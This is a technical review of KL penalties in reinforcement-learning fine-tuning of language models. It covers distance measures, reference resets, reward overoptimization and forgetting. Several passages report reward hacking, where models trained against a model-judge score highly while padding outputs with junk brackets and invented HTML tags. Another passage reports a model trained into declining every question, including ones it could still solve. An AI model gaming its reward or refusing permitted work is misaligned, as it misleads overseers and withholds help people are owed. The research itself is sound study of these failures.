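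The Qwen team also tried using divergence to guide training. Giving more weight to the tokens whose probabilities had recently changed most raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on three mathematics tests from 42.5% to 45.1%, while giving more weight to those that had changed least raised it from 42.5% to 44.9%. The two methods helped about equally, so the experiment offers little support for concentrating training on the tokens that change most.

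### From tokens to whole responses

A policy can be close to its base at most tokens and still be far from it over a whole response. Suppose the two models agree exactly at 980 positions of a 1,000-token response, and at each of the other 20 the policy gives 80% to a token that the base gives 30%. The sequence KL is then 10.7 nats, an average of only 0.011 per token.

Sequence KL grows quickly with longer responses and looser training. The DAPO model's 280 swaps made up 7.8% of the tokens on AIME 2024, which implies responses of roughly 3,600 tokens. If a tenth of those 3,600 positions shifted as much as in the last example, the sequence KL would be about 190 nats, or 0.05 per token. The shifts are hypothetical and only illustrate the scale, because *Sparse but Critical* reports JS divergences, which can't be summed into a sequence KL.

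*Tulu 3* gives KL curves for PPO runs with checkable rewards, measured mostly from a DPO model. In the final 70-billion-parameter run, KL on school mathematics problems stayed well below 1, which the researchers thought was probably due to the low learning rate. When they tried a higher rate, KL could rise sharply at the start and average scores could fall. In the final run, the model's MATH score rose only from 62.3% to 63.0%, and its GSM8K score stayed at 93.5%.

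The starting model also affected how far RL moved it. In trials on GSM8K, RL from an SFT model reached the same training reward as RL from the stronger DPO model, but with a larger KL at the same β. This fits the minimum derived earlier, $\ln(1/p)$, since a model that succeeds less often has to move further to succeed every time. But a larger KL didn't always bring a higher reward, and it usually came with lower average scores across the full set of evaluations.

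Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) plots KL for a much longer effort, which took about 16,000 GPU-hours on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The curves don't show the total distance from the original Qwen base, because training began from a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and because the Nvidia team, like DeepSeek, reset the reference policy several times. The resets usually came when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

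The table gives the available figures in nats per token and per response, treating the mathematics and instruction-following values as per-token and the Tülu value as per-response. Lengths marked "assumed" are used only to convert between the two.

| Run | Measured from | Response length | Nats per token | Nats per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics, Huan and colleagues | Base model | 1,000 tokens (assumed) | 0.084 | 84 |
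| The same, with longer reasoning | Base model | 10,000 tokens (assumed) | 0.084 | 840 |
| The same model on instruction following | Base model | 300 tokens (assumed) | 0.019 | 6 |
| Tülu 3 70B, school mathematics | DPO model | 200 tokens (assumed) | Under 0.005 | Under 1 |
| GPT-2, positive continuations, Ziegler and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 24 tokens | 0.42 | 10 |

The Tülu run and the unpenalized Qwen run both used checkable rewards, but under these assumptions their per-token distances differ by a factor of at least 17. We can therefore infer little about how far a model has moved just from knowing that it was trained with "reasoning RL". The two runs differed in learning rate, penalty, starting model and length of training.

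All the reasoning models measured here have public weights. Measuring a closed model the same way requires next-token probabilities from both the trained model and its base, which outsiders rarely have. OpenAI and Anthropic published KL figures for some of their RLHF models between 2019 and 2022, but it is unclear whether any laboratory has done so for the reasoning training of a closed frontier model. A 140-step run on a 14-billion-parameter model is a poor basis for estimating how far that training moves a frontier model.

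### Why few weights change

RL also leaves most of a model's stored weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after RL, versus 6% to 15% after SFT. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started directly from its base model, the figure was 86.0%.

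Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO and similar methods as RL, and those methods left the largest shares of weights unchanged. In the four runs that sampled responses from the policy during training, between 68.5% and 86.0% of the weights stayed the same.

RL changed a minority of the model's weights, and the share was similar in nearly every layer and weight matrix, apart from the normalization layers, which hardly changed. The update to each matrix was nearly full-rank, meaning it acted in almost as many independent directions as the matrix allows.

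Training only that minority of weights was enough to reproduce the original result. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a run of PRIME, an RL method that also scores intermediate steps, and froze every weight that the first run had left unchanged. The new model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, against 69.8% for the original. The two models' weights were identical within a tolerance of 0.0001.

Some of the apparent sparsity may come from rounding. The checkpoints store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If training changes such a weight by less than half that gap, the stored value stays the same. RL often uses much smaller learning rates than SFT, so rounding could hide more of its changes. Mukherjee and colleagues also treat two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001, which mainly affects weights very close to zero.

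Like other measures of weight change, the share of changed weights is a poor guide to how differently a model behaves after training. A small share can also be a large number of weights. In DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, for example, 31.5% of the weights changed, or about 2.2 billion.

A third measure is the size of the weight changes. *Sparse but Critical* divides the sum of the absolute changes by the combined absolute size of the weights before and after training. For Qwen2.5-32B, this ratio was 0.0014 after RL and 0.0035 after SFT on an equally large dataset for the same number of steps. For the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, it was 0.0014 after RL and 0.0094 after SFT.

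Such a ratio has one value for each pair of models, but KL also depends on the prompts. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, the SFT model's KL from the base was 4.4 times the RL model's on mathematics and 15 times on instruction following, although neither model's weights changed between the tests.

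## What changes when the KL penalty is strong, weak or absent?

With a KL penalty, training maximizes the expected reward minus a charge for distance from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. At β = 0.1, a policy 5 nats from its reference has 0.5 subtracted from its reward. How much this penalty restrains the policy depends mainly on what kind of reward it can gain by moving away from the reference.

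### The policy that the penalty aims at

For each prompt, a single policy maximizes the objective, and it has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the reference policy with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over β. This follows from rewriting the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ as $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where $Z(x)$ is the normalizing constant. The first term doesn't depend on the policy $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

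On a task with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, reweighting multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference passes 20% of the time, its odds are 1 to 4. At β = 1 the odds grow 2.7-fold, so the optimal policy passes 40% of the time and lies 0.11 nats from the reference. At β = 0.1 they grow 22,000-fold, and the optimal policy passes 99.98% of the time at a distance of 1.607 nats. The closest policy that always passes is ln 5, or 1.609 nats, from the reference, so lowering β further can add only 0.002 nats.

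A learned reward may have no such ceiling. If the reference policy's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy raises the average score by $1/\beta$ and has a KL divergence of $1/(2\beta^2)$ nats from the reference policy. Halving $\beta$ therefore quadruples the divergence.

| β | Pass rate from 20% | Nats | Pass rate from 0.1% | Nats | Gain in a normally distributed score | Nats |
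|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.001 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 | 0.7% | 0.008 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 1.45 | 13% | 0.51 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.61 | 96% | 6.4 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 1.61 | 100% | 6.9 | 100 | 5,000 |

The trend in the last column can't continue forever, because a real model has a finite number of responses of a given length and one of them has the highest score. But over the range that RLHF runs cover, lowering β keeps moving the model further from its base distribution if the reward is a learned score, whereas it soon stops having that effect if the reward is pass or fail.

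The middle columns show that a penalty has the largest effect on tasks the reference model rarely solves. A β of 0.2 barely affects the 20% task but leaves the 0.1% task mostly unsolved.

With any positive β, however small, the optimum keeps all passing responses in their original relative proportions. When β is zero, every policy that always passes is equally good, including one that gives the same memorized solution each time. The policy a run approaches then depends on the training algorithm, and training on the policy's own samples tends to lead to policies close to the starting one.

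### Varying the penalty on a learned reward

Real runs usually stop before they reach the optimum, so β's effect in practice has to be measured experimentally. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty while training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size. With stronger penalties, KL levelled off during training and the gold score settled earlier. When they plotted gold score against KL, all the runs followed the same curve, so a penalized policy scored no better than an unpenalized one stopped at the same KL.

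The penalty did raise the proxy score at each distance, as expected from the formula, because the penalized optimum has the highest reward attainable for its KL. But the gold reward did not measurably improve, so in that setting using KL more efficiently only widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also couldn't explain why PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

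More recent results conflict with the comparison to early stopping. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the results. They tuned β for each model size and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. The penalized 3-billion-parameter model still beat the dataset's responses 53% of the time, against 44% for the unpenalized one. If the penalty only had the effect of stopping training early, the two models should have performed about equally well. However, Gao and colleagues used a different algorithm, PPO, with the penalty in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO with the penalty in the loss, where the usual KL estimator gives a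 different gradient.

Ackermann and colleagues then trained models on GSM8K with two kinds of reward. One was a rule that checked the final answer. The other was a score from 1 to 5 from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model that was given the correct answer. Both also rewarded correct formatting. The instruction-following figures are win rates, and the GSM8K figures are test accuracies.

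| Task and reward | Model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
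| GSM8K, rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty helped in all five comparisons where a model supplied the reward, but in neither of the two where a rule did. Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained against the judge ended up far worse than it started. In the smaller model's unpenalized run, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early, and the researchers saw outputs full of unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags.

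On the rule-based reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. The β of 0.05 was a conservative value carried over from the RLHF experiments without tuning, so a smaller one might have lowered the score less. The optimum of the penalized objective is also unlikely to explain the drop. A correct answer earned a reward of 2, so at β = 0.05 the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{40}$, enough to make a correct answer practically certain on almost any solvable problem. More likely, the penalty slowed training, as Ackermann and colleagues say it does in practice.

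The last column of the table shows gradient regularization, which doesn't measure distance from the starting model. It penalizes the size of the policy gradient, which steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward models tend to be more accurate there, because exploitable errors are often sharp peaks in the score. Their proof assumes a continuous space of actions and a normally distributed policy, neither of which describes a language model, and it doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong. The method nonetheless did better than the KL penalty in all seven rows, so staying near the starting model is evidently not the only way to avoid exploiting a flawed reward.

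### Do checkable rewards need a penalty?

The KL penalty is used because a reward model's scores become less reliable as the trained policy moves away from the samples the reward model was trained on. A program that compares an answer with the known solution doesn't become less reliable in this way, so the penalty may be unnecessary in reasoning RL. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to justify removing the penalty from training that shortens a model's reasoning, where a program can check both correctness and length. The paper adds that the penalty may restrict useful updates, and that removing it avoids keeping a reference model in memory.

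One study trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, without a KL penalty. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 59.0% to 59.9%, while the average response shrank from 10,178 tokens to 2,186. Training can therefore succeed without the penalty, but the method also dropped GRPO's normalization and gave zero reward to any response over a length limit, so the effect of removing the penalty can't be isolated.

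A second argument is that the total KL penalty grows with response length, so a coefficient that is negligible for chat can be severe for long reasoning. At the 0.084 nats per token that Huan and colleagues measured on mathematics, a 10,000-token response accumulates 840 nats. With β = 0.001, the penalty would be 0.84, almost the entire reward for a correct answer, whereas the penalty for a 200-token answer would be only 0.017.

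Nvidia's researchers kept a KL penalty anyway. *Scaling Up RL* accepts that models diverge naturally as they learn to reason at length, but says this is a reason to drop the penalty mostly in runs that start from a base model. Nvidia's run started from the same distilled Qwen model as the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. That model could already write coherent long reasoning, so the researchers saw less need for it to move far and more need to keep training stable over a very long run.

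Nvidia's main evidence concerns entropy. Under plain GRPO without a penalty, the policy's entropy fell sharply early in training and stayed low, which left few differences between responses to learn from. A penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced the collapse, as did DAPO's looser upper clipping threshold and an entropy bonus that switched on when entropy fell below a target. Nvidia combined the penalty with DAPO's clipping. The comparison supports the penalty as one of several remedies, but doesn't show that a run using DAPO's clipping also needs it.

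Even with a checkable reward, training can start to reduce accuracy on hard questions. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH with a rule-based reward and no regularization, and grouped the test questions by how well the model had done on similar ones before training. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest group kept rising, from 87.0% to 87.9%. With gradient regularization, the hardest group reached 16.2%. The differences are small, and the experiment included no run with a KL penalty. By the formula above, a strong KL penalty limits improvement most on the hardest questions, so it would be an odd remedy.

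### What published recipes do

Developers haven't settled on one approach to the KL penalty. The table below covers reasoning runs and relies on other researchers' descriptions for some of them. Nvidia describes DAPO, and Ackermann and colleagues describe Olmo 3, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. The table also includes *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to reach correct answers in fewer tokens.

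| Recipe | KL penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Yes, from the starting model | Kept the RLHF objective |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Yes, with a new reference every 400 steps | Room to explore, balanced against stability |
| DAPO | No | Models diverge naturally when they learn long reasoning |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Yes, β = 0.0001, with occasional resets | Stability and entropy |
| GLM-4.5 | No | Allows more change from the base model |
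| Kimi K2 | Yes | Training stability |
| Ayoub and colleagues | Yes, from a reference updated during training | Standard practice in policy-gradient methods |
| Olmo 3 | No | Allows more change from the base model |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | A program can check correctness and length |

The models marked "yes" in the table are constrained to very different degrees. In Tülu 3's trials, runs with a larger KL divergence usually scored lower on other tests, so the choice of penalty strength mattered. Nvidia's coefficient is so small that it hardly restricts the optimal policy. Making a one-in-a-million solution certain takes 13.8 nats of KL divergence, which would reduce a reward of 1 by only 0.0014.

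If such a penalty has an effect, it must come from the course of training. Nvidia used the k3 estimator, and Zhao and colleagues write out the resulting GRPO gradient. Leaving clipping aside, each sampled token pushes its own log-probability up or down with a weight of

$$\hat{A} + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_0(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})} - 1\right)$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the advantage. If RL has made a token more probable than it was under the reference, the ratio is below 1, and the penalty can reduce the weight by at most β, or 0.0001. If RL has cut a token from 50% to 0.005%, the ratio is 10,000, and the penalty adds about 1, as much as an advantage of one standard deviation. The penalty therefore barely resists the promotion of new tokens, but it pushes back hard on the rare occasions when the policy samples a token it has almost abandoned.

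This asymmetry may explain part of what Nvidia saw, including sudden spikes in KL. It probably doesn't explain all of the effect on entropy, because a token held at 0.005% probability contributes almost no entropy.

### Resetting the reference

The Nvidia researchers found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss as training went on, and the policy then learned less and less. Like DeepSeek, they reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy, which returns the penalty to zero.

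Repeated resets undo much of the original constraint. Each round multiplies the current distribution by $e^{r/\beta}$, so if every round reaches its optimum, the policy after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Ackermann and colleagues derive this result and point out that it equals the optimum of a single run with a penalty of β/k. In the task that the original reference passes 20% of the time, five rounds at β = 1 raise the pass rate to 40%, 65%, 83%, 93% and 97%. No round moves the policy more than 0.12 nats from its latest reference. The five distances add up to 0.38 nats, but the final policy is 1.45 nats from the original. With a normally distributed reward, this gap widens faster because the total distance grows with the square of the number of rounds. Ten rounds of 0.5 nats each move the policy 50 nats from the original.

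DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, in 26 rounds of 400. If every round had converged, the final model would have matched one trained with a penalty 1/26 as strong as the nominal β. The rounds may not have converged, so the effective penalty on distance from the base model is unknown, but it was almost certainly much weaker than β suggests.

If that were all resets did, a smaller β would do just as well. To test this, Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They swept β in runs with a fixed reference, and compared these with runs that reset the reference every 200 steps. The gold model preferred the trained model's summaries to the dataset's own this often:

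| Model | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets. The runs with resets also used β values several times higher, from 0.2 to 0.4 instead of 0.03 to 0.08, so the KL penalty constrained the policy more strongly in each round.

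They then tested a schedule that lowered the coefficient to β/i in round $i$ but kept the original reference. If every round converged, this run would pass through the same sequence of policies as the run with resets. The schedule clearly beat a fixed β, but the resets still reached higher gold scores. In another comparison, a run with β = 0.3 and five resets had about the same proxy reward as a run with β = 0.06 and no resets, as the formula roughly predicts, but a much higher gold reward. Two runs with similar theoretical optima and proxy scores can thus differ in quality because, in practice, training takes different routes.

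Their explanation is that resets regularize the gradient indirectly. In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient grew at the start of each round while the reward climbed, then shrank once the reward levelled off. As the gradient shrank, so did the reward model's error on the policy's current outputs. The next round therefore began where the reward model was more accurate, and the new reference held the policy near that region. Keeping the old reference would not hold it there. Longer rounds worked better, which fits the explanation, but they require more compute.

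Resets did less well on the instruction-following task. They did slightly better than a fixed reference for the 0.5-billion-parameter model (17.4% against 16.9%) but worse for the 3-billion-parameter one (49.2% against 52.8%). For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process with three random seeds, and resets did better with only one of them. Updating the reference in DPO didn't consistently improve results on the summaries either.

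The evidence from reasoning runs is weaker still. When Nvidia's researchers reset the reference model after a sharp drop in performance on competitive programming problems, training recovered. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's accumulated state, and later stages changed the data, the reward, the number of samples per prompt or the permitted length, so the recovery can't be credited to the new reference alone. Ayoub and colleagues also adopted a moving reference as one part of a larger recipe.

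### When a penalty gives no protection

The formula for the optimum holds only if $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses, is finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of a high score falls more slowly than exponentially. $Z$ is then infinite for every β, and no optimum exists.

Suppose the chance that the reference policy produces a response scoring above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A score above a million then occurs once in a trillion responses. A policy that gives such a response once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has an average score of at least 1,000 and a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. Even at β = 10, the penalty is just 0.2. A still rarer and higher-scoring response would give a higher average score at a smaller KL divergence, so for any β, some policy of this kind gains more in score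 than it loses to the penalty. If the high scores are errors unrelated to quality, the policy is no better than the reference.

When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the paper reaches the opposite conclusion, that optimal policies achieve ever higher true quality as the penalty weakens. The paper also examines the tails of existing reward models and finds them consistent with light-tailed error. The heavy-tailed result therefore describes a risk for possible future rewards more than a problem with current ones.

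A penalty can also fail when the reward is bounded. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a scoring rule meant to discourage made-up answers. The rule gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With λ = 4.5, the best strategy is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds 82%, but training can produce a model that declines every question.

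Write the probability of answering as $\sigma(v)$, where σ is the logistic function and $v$ is a number that training adjusts. The gradients of the expected score and of the KL penalty are

$$\frac{d}{dv}\,\text{score} = \sigma'(v)\, m \qquad\qquad \frac{d}{dv} D_{\text{KL}} = \sigma'(v)\,(v - v_0)$$

where $m$ is the average score from answering and $v_0$ is the starting value. Both contain $\sigma'(v)$, which vanishes as the model approaches never answering. If the model starts out answering 88% of questions, the penalty's pull back is 0.50β when the rate has dropped to 50%. It is 0.065β at 1% and 0.0011β at 0.01%. The further the answer rate falls, the weaker the pull.

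By the bound on eliminating a behaviour, a model that initially declines 12% of the time can also learn to decline every question with a KL divergence of only ln(1/0.12), or 2.1 nats. If the model is right half the time and λ = 4.5, answering loses 1.75 points on average, so switching to universal refusal raises its average reward by 1.54 points. The KL penalty would outweigh that gain only if β were above 0.73, and Che and colleagues put typical RLHF coefficients between 0.001 and 0.05.

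The damage depends on questions sharing parameters. A model with a separately adjustable $v$ for each question would learn to answer those it can solve, but with shared parameters, learning to decline hard questions also makes the model less likely to answer easy ones. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from its negative starting value towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. GRPO's normalization also removes the designed penalty once fewer than about one response per group is an answer, which moves the learned threshold from 82% to 50%.

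Che and colleagues report the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which stopped answering questions it could still solve within ten optimizer steps. One run with a 7-billion-parameter model later escaped the collapse, as their theory allows. Their proofs cover simplified policies, not ordinary transformers, in which the same weights determine both whether the model answers and what it says.

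The protection a KL penalty gives depends on which model comes first in the divergence. A policy-first penalty guarantees only an exponentially small minimum answer rate, whereas a reference-first penalty would keep the rate above a level roughly proportional to β. Putting k3 in the loss, as is common, follows the reference-first gradient at each token, so it may offer some protection that the intended policy-first penalty lacks.

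## Why does reinforcement learning stay close without a penalty, and does the distance predict forgetting?

Without a KL penalty, the RL objective doesn't limit how far a policy moves from its starting model. Yet in the experiment by Huan and colleagues, unpenalized RL moved a model less per token than SFT did. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that this closeness is typical of RL and explains why RL causes less catastrophic forgetting than SFT. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of existing abilities when a model learns a new task.

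### What RL and SFT forget

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They trained some models by SFT and others by GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT answers came from stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They measured forgetting by the drop in score on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

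A single hyperparameter setting can make either method look bad, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. As the RL models got better at the new task, their scores on the six benchmarks barely changed. The SFT models improved only by losing other abilities. The loss was steepest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop elsewhere. The researchers found the same contrast when they trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can and tested it on opening and closing drawers.

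### The forgetting law

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that one quantity predicts forgetting whatever the training method:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

The starting model $\pi_0$ is the first argument of the distance. The prompts $x$ come from the new task, so engineers can compute the distance during training without any data on the abilities they hope to preserve.

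To test the law over many runs, the researchers pretrained a small image network on 500 handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it only on digits and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. The digit task was to output any digit with the same parity as the one pictured, so "0" and "8" were both correct for a picture of a 4. As in most language tasks, many different output distributions earn a perfect score.

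These distributions can be very different distances from the pretrained one. Suppose the pretrained network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 20% on a picture of a 4. A fine-tuned network that gives 96% to "0" and 1% to each of the other even digits is no more accurate, but it has moved 2.1 nats.

When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL, the SFT and RL runs fell on a single curve, and a quadratic fit explained 96% of the variance. Two arbitrary ways of choosing the SFT labels gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting but the same curve. For the language models, the quadratic fit explained 71%, and they attribute the remaining variance to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

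Other measures explained less of the variance in the image task. Total variation distance explained 80%, and changes in weights or internal activations explained between 34% and 58%. But the policy-first KL explained 93%, so the experiment gives only a slight reason to prefer one order of the KL over the other.

The same experiments are relevant to the sparse weight changes that Mukherjee and colleagues reported. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the models were equally good but the weight changes were not sparse. In their setting, 16-bit rounding had caused the sparsity.

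A correlation across runs doesn't show that KL causes forgetting, so the researchers also built an "oracle" for the image task. It removes the wrong digits from the pretrained network's output distribution and keeps the relative probabilities of the right ones. Of all the distributions that are always correct, the result is the closest to the pretrained network's. SFT on labels drawn from it forgot even less than RL. In another test, SFT on an RL model's outputs matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. Both results suggest that the distribution a model learns matters more than the training algorithm.

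### Reweighting the model's own answers

RL differs from SFT in two ways that could explain why it stays close. It trains on the policy's own samples, and it pushes probability away from wrong answers. A concurrent study by Lai and colleagues had credited the wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two explanations by training on the chemistry questions with four objectives:

| Objective | Whose answers it trains on | Uses wrong answers | Result |
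|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The policy's own | Yes | Small KL, little forgetting |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The policy's own | No | Much like GRPO |
| SimPO | Other models' | Yes | Much like SFT |
| SFT | Another model's | No | Larger KL, more forgetting |

The source of the answers caused the difference. On-policy training uses the model's own samples, so it can only reinforce answers the model already produces. If a model can solve a problem by a familiar method or by one it almost never uses, RL will nearly always sample and reinforce the familiar one. SFT teaches whichever method the demonstrations use, no matter how unlikely the model was to use it.

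Shenfeld and colleagues turn this into a theorem by describing each round of RL as two projections. The first keeps only the policy's successful samples, which gives the nearest distribution that always succeeds, with the minimum KL of $\ln(1/p)$ derived earlier. The second fits the policy to those samples, which moves it as close to that distribution as the model family allows. Under the theorem's conditions, repeating the two steps leads to the policy with the smallest $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ among all policies in the family that always succeed.

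The theorem applies only to a single choice from a finite set of responses, with a reward of 1 or 0. It also requires the policies to form an exponential family, which neural networks generally don't, as the paper acknowledges. Every policy in such a family gives each response some probability, so none can succeed every time, and the result makes sense only as a limit. The theorem concerns minimizing the KL with the policy first, whereas the law uses the KL with the starting model first.

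Another condition is that training nearly completes each projection, while real RL takes small gradient steps. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 20% of the time, correct answer B 10%, and wrong answers otherwise. The nearest policy that is right 95% of the time keeps A twice as common as B and is 0.96 nats from the original model. If training instead follows the exact policy gradient, with one adjustable score each for A, B and "wrong", A gains faster because the policy samples it more often. By the time accuracy reaches 95%, A is 6.8 times as common as B, and the policy is 1.07 nats from its start. SFT on demonstrations that all use B would have to move the model about 2 nats for it to give B 95% of the time.

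In this example, RL ends near the closest solution but not at it, and it loses some variety during training. A similar overshoot may be why SFT on the oracle's labels beat RL.

### Old and new modes

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also credits on-policy data, but its explanation starts from the shape of the model's distribution. RL abandons old behaviour less readily than SFT, although one would expect the opposite because matching a target with SFT is mode-covering and KL-penalized RL is mode-seeking.

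They reproduced both outcomes with bell curves. The target had an old mode holding 75% of the probability and a new mode holding 25%. A policy consisting of a single bell curve on the old mode had to leave that mode to reach the new one. By the time it had made 90% of the possible gain on the new mode, its overlap with the old mode had fallen by 0.64 under the SFT-like objective and 0.70 under the RL-like one.

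When the policy instead had two humps, the RL-like objective moved the spare hump onto the new mode and left the old hump almost untouched. The SFT-like objective also took probability from the old hump, and the overlap fell by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the two-humped policy because they already contain many kinds of behaviour. Even with two humps, the RL-like objective started to cause forgetting when the new mode was far from the spare hump.

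Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove results for the same two-mode picture. Let $w$ be the share of probability the model gives to the old mode, written as the logistic function of an adjustable number $\phi$. Under SFT on new data alone,

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{new data}}\big[\Pr(\text{old mode} \mid y)\big] - w$$

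The expectation measures how often new data looks as if it came from the old mode. If the modes are six standard deviations apart and $w$ is 0.5, the expectation is at most 0.006, so the right-hand side is strongly negative. The old mode's share keeps falling towards zero, even though the model can represent that mode perfectly. If a fraction of the data is old examples, the share stops falling when it reaches that fraction.

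The RL objective has an optimum at the correct share of the old mode. The pull that distorts an already correct old mode shrinks as the separation $\delta$ between the modes grows. The bound on this pull contains the factor $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, which is 0.14 at a separation of four standard deviations and 0.0003 at eight.

Much of this contrast follows from the choice of targets. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan give RL a target that includes the old behaviour, while SFT trains only on the new. Such a target can represent RL with a KL penalty, but an unpenalized reward for correct chemistry answers has no term for old behaviour. They also find that TTT-Discover, a nearly on-policy method, can put all its probability on the higher-reward mode if its KL penalty is too weak. Their theory therefore explains retention with a penalty better than retention without one.

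The penalty seems to matter little in practice. Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen instruct models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that GRPO gave much the same trade-off with a penalty (β = 0.05) as without one (β = 0), except when Llama was trained on instruction following. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports only a modest effect from the standard GRPO penalty.

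### Is on-policy sampling enough?

The oracle experiment implies that SFT on a model's own correct answers should cause very little forgetting, since those answers come from the always-correct distribution nearest to the model. Chen and colleagues tested this on language models by training on up to five correct answers per prompt from the starting model, and still saw severe forgetting. Most of the forgetting disappeared when they generated fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data.

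The likely explanation is that a model trained repeatedly on a few fixed answers learns those particular answers rather than the distribution behind them. In GRPO, a prompt that the policy always answers correctly stops contributing to the update. Staying close therefore seems to depend on continually renewing the data as well as on the target.

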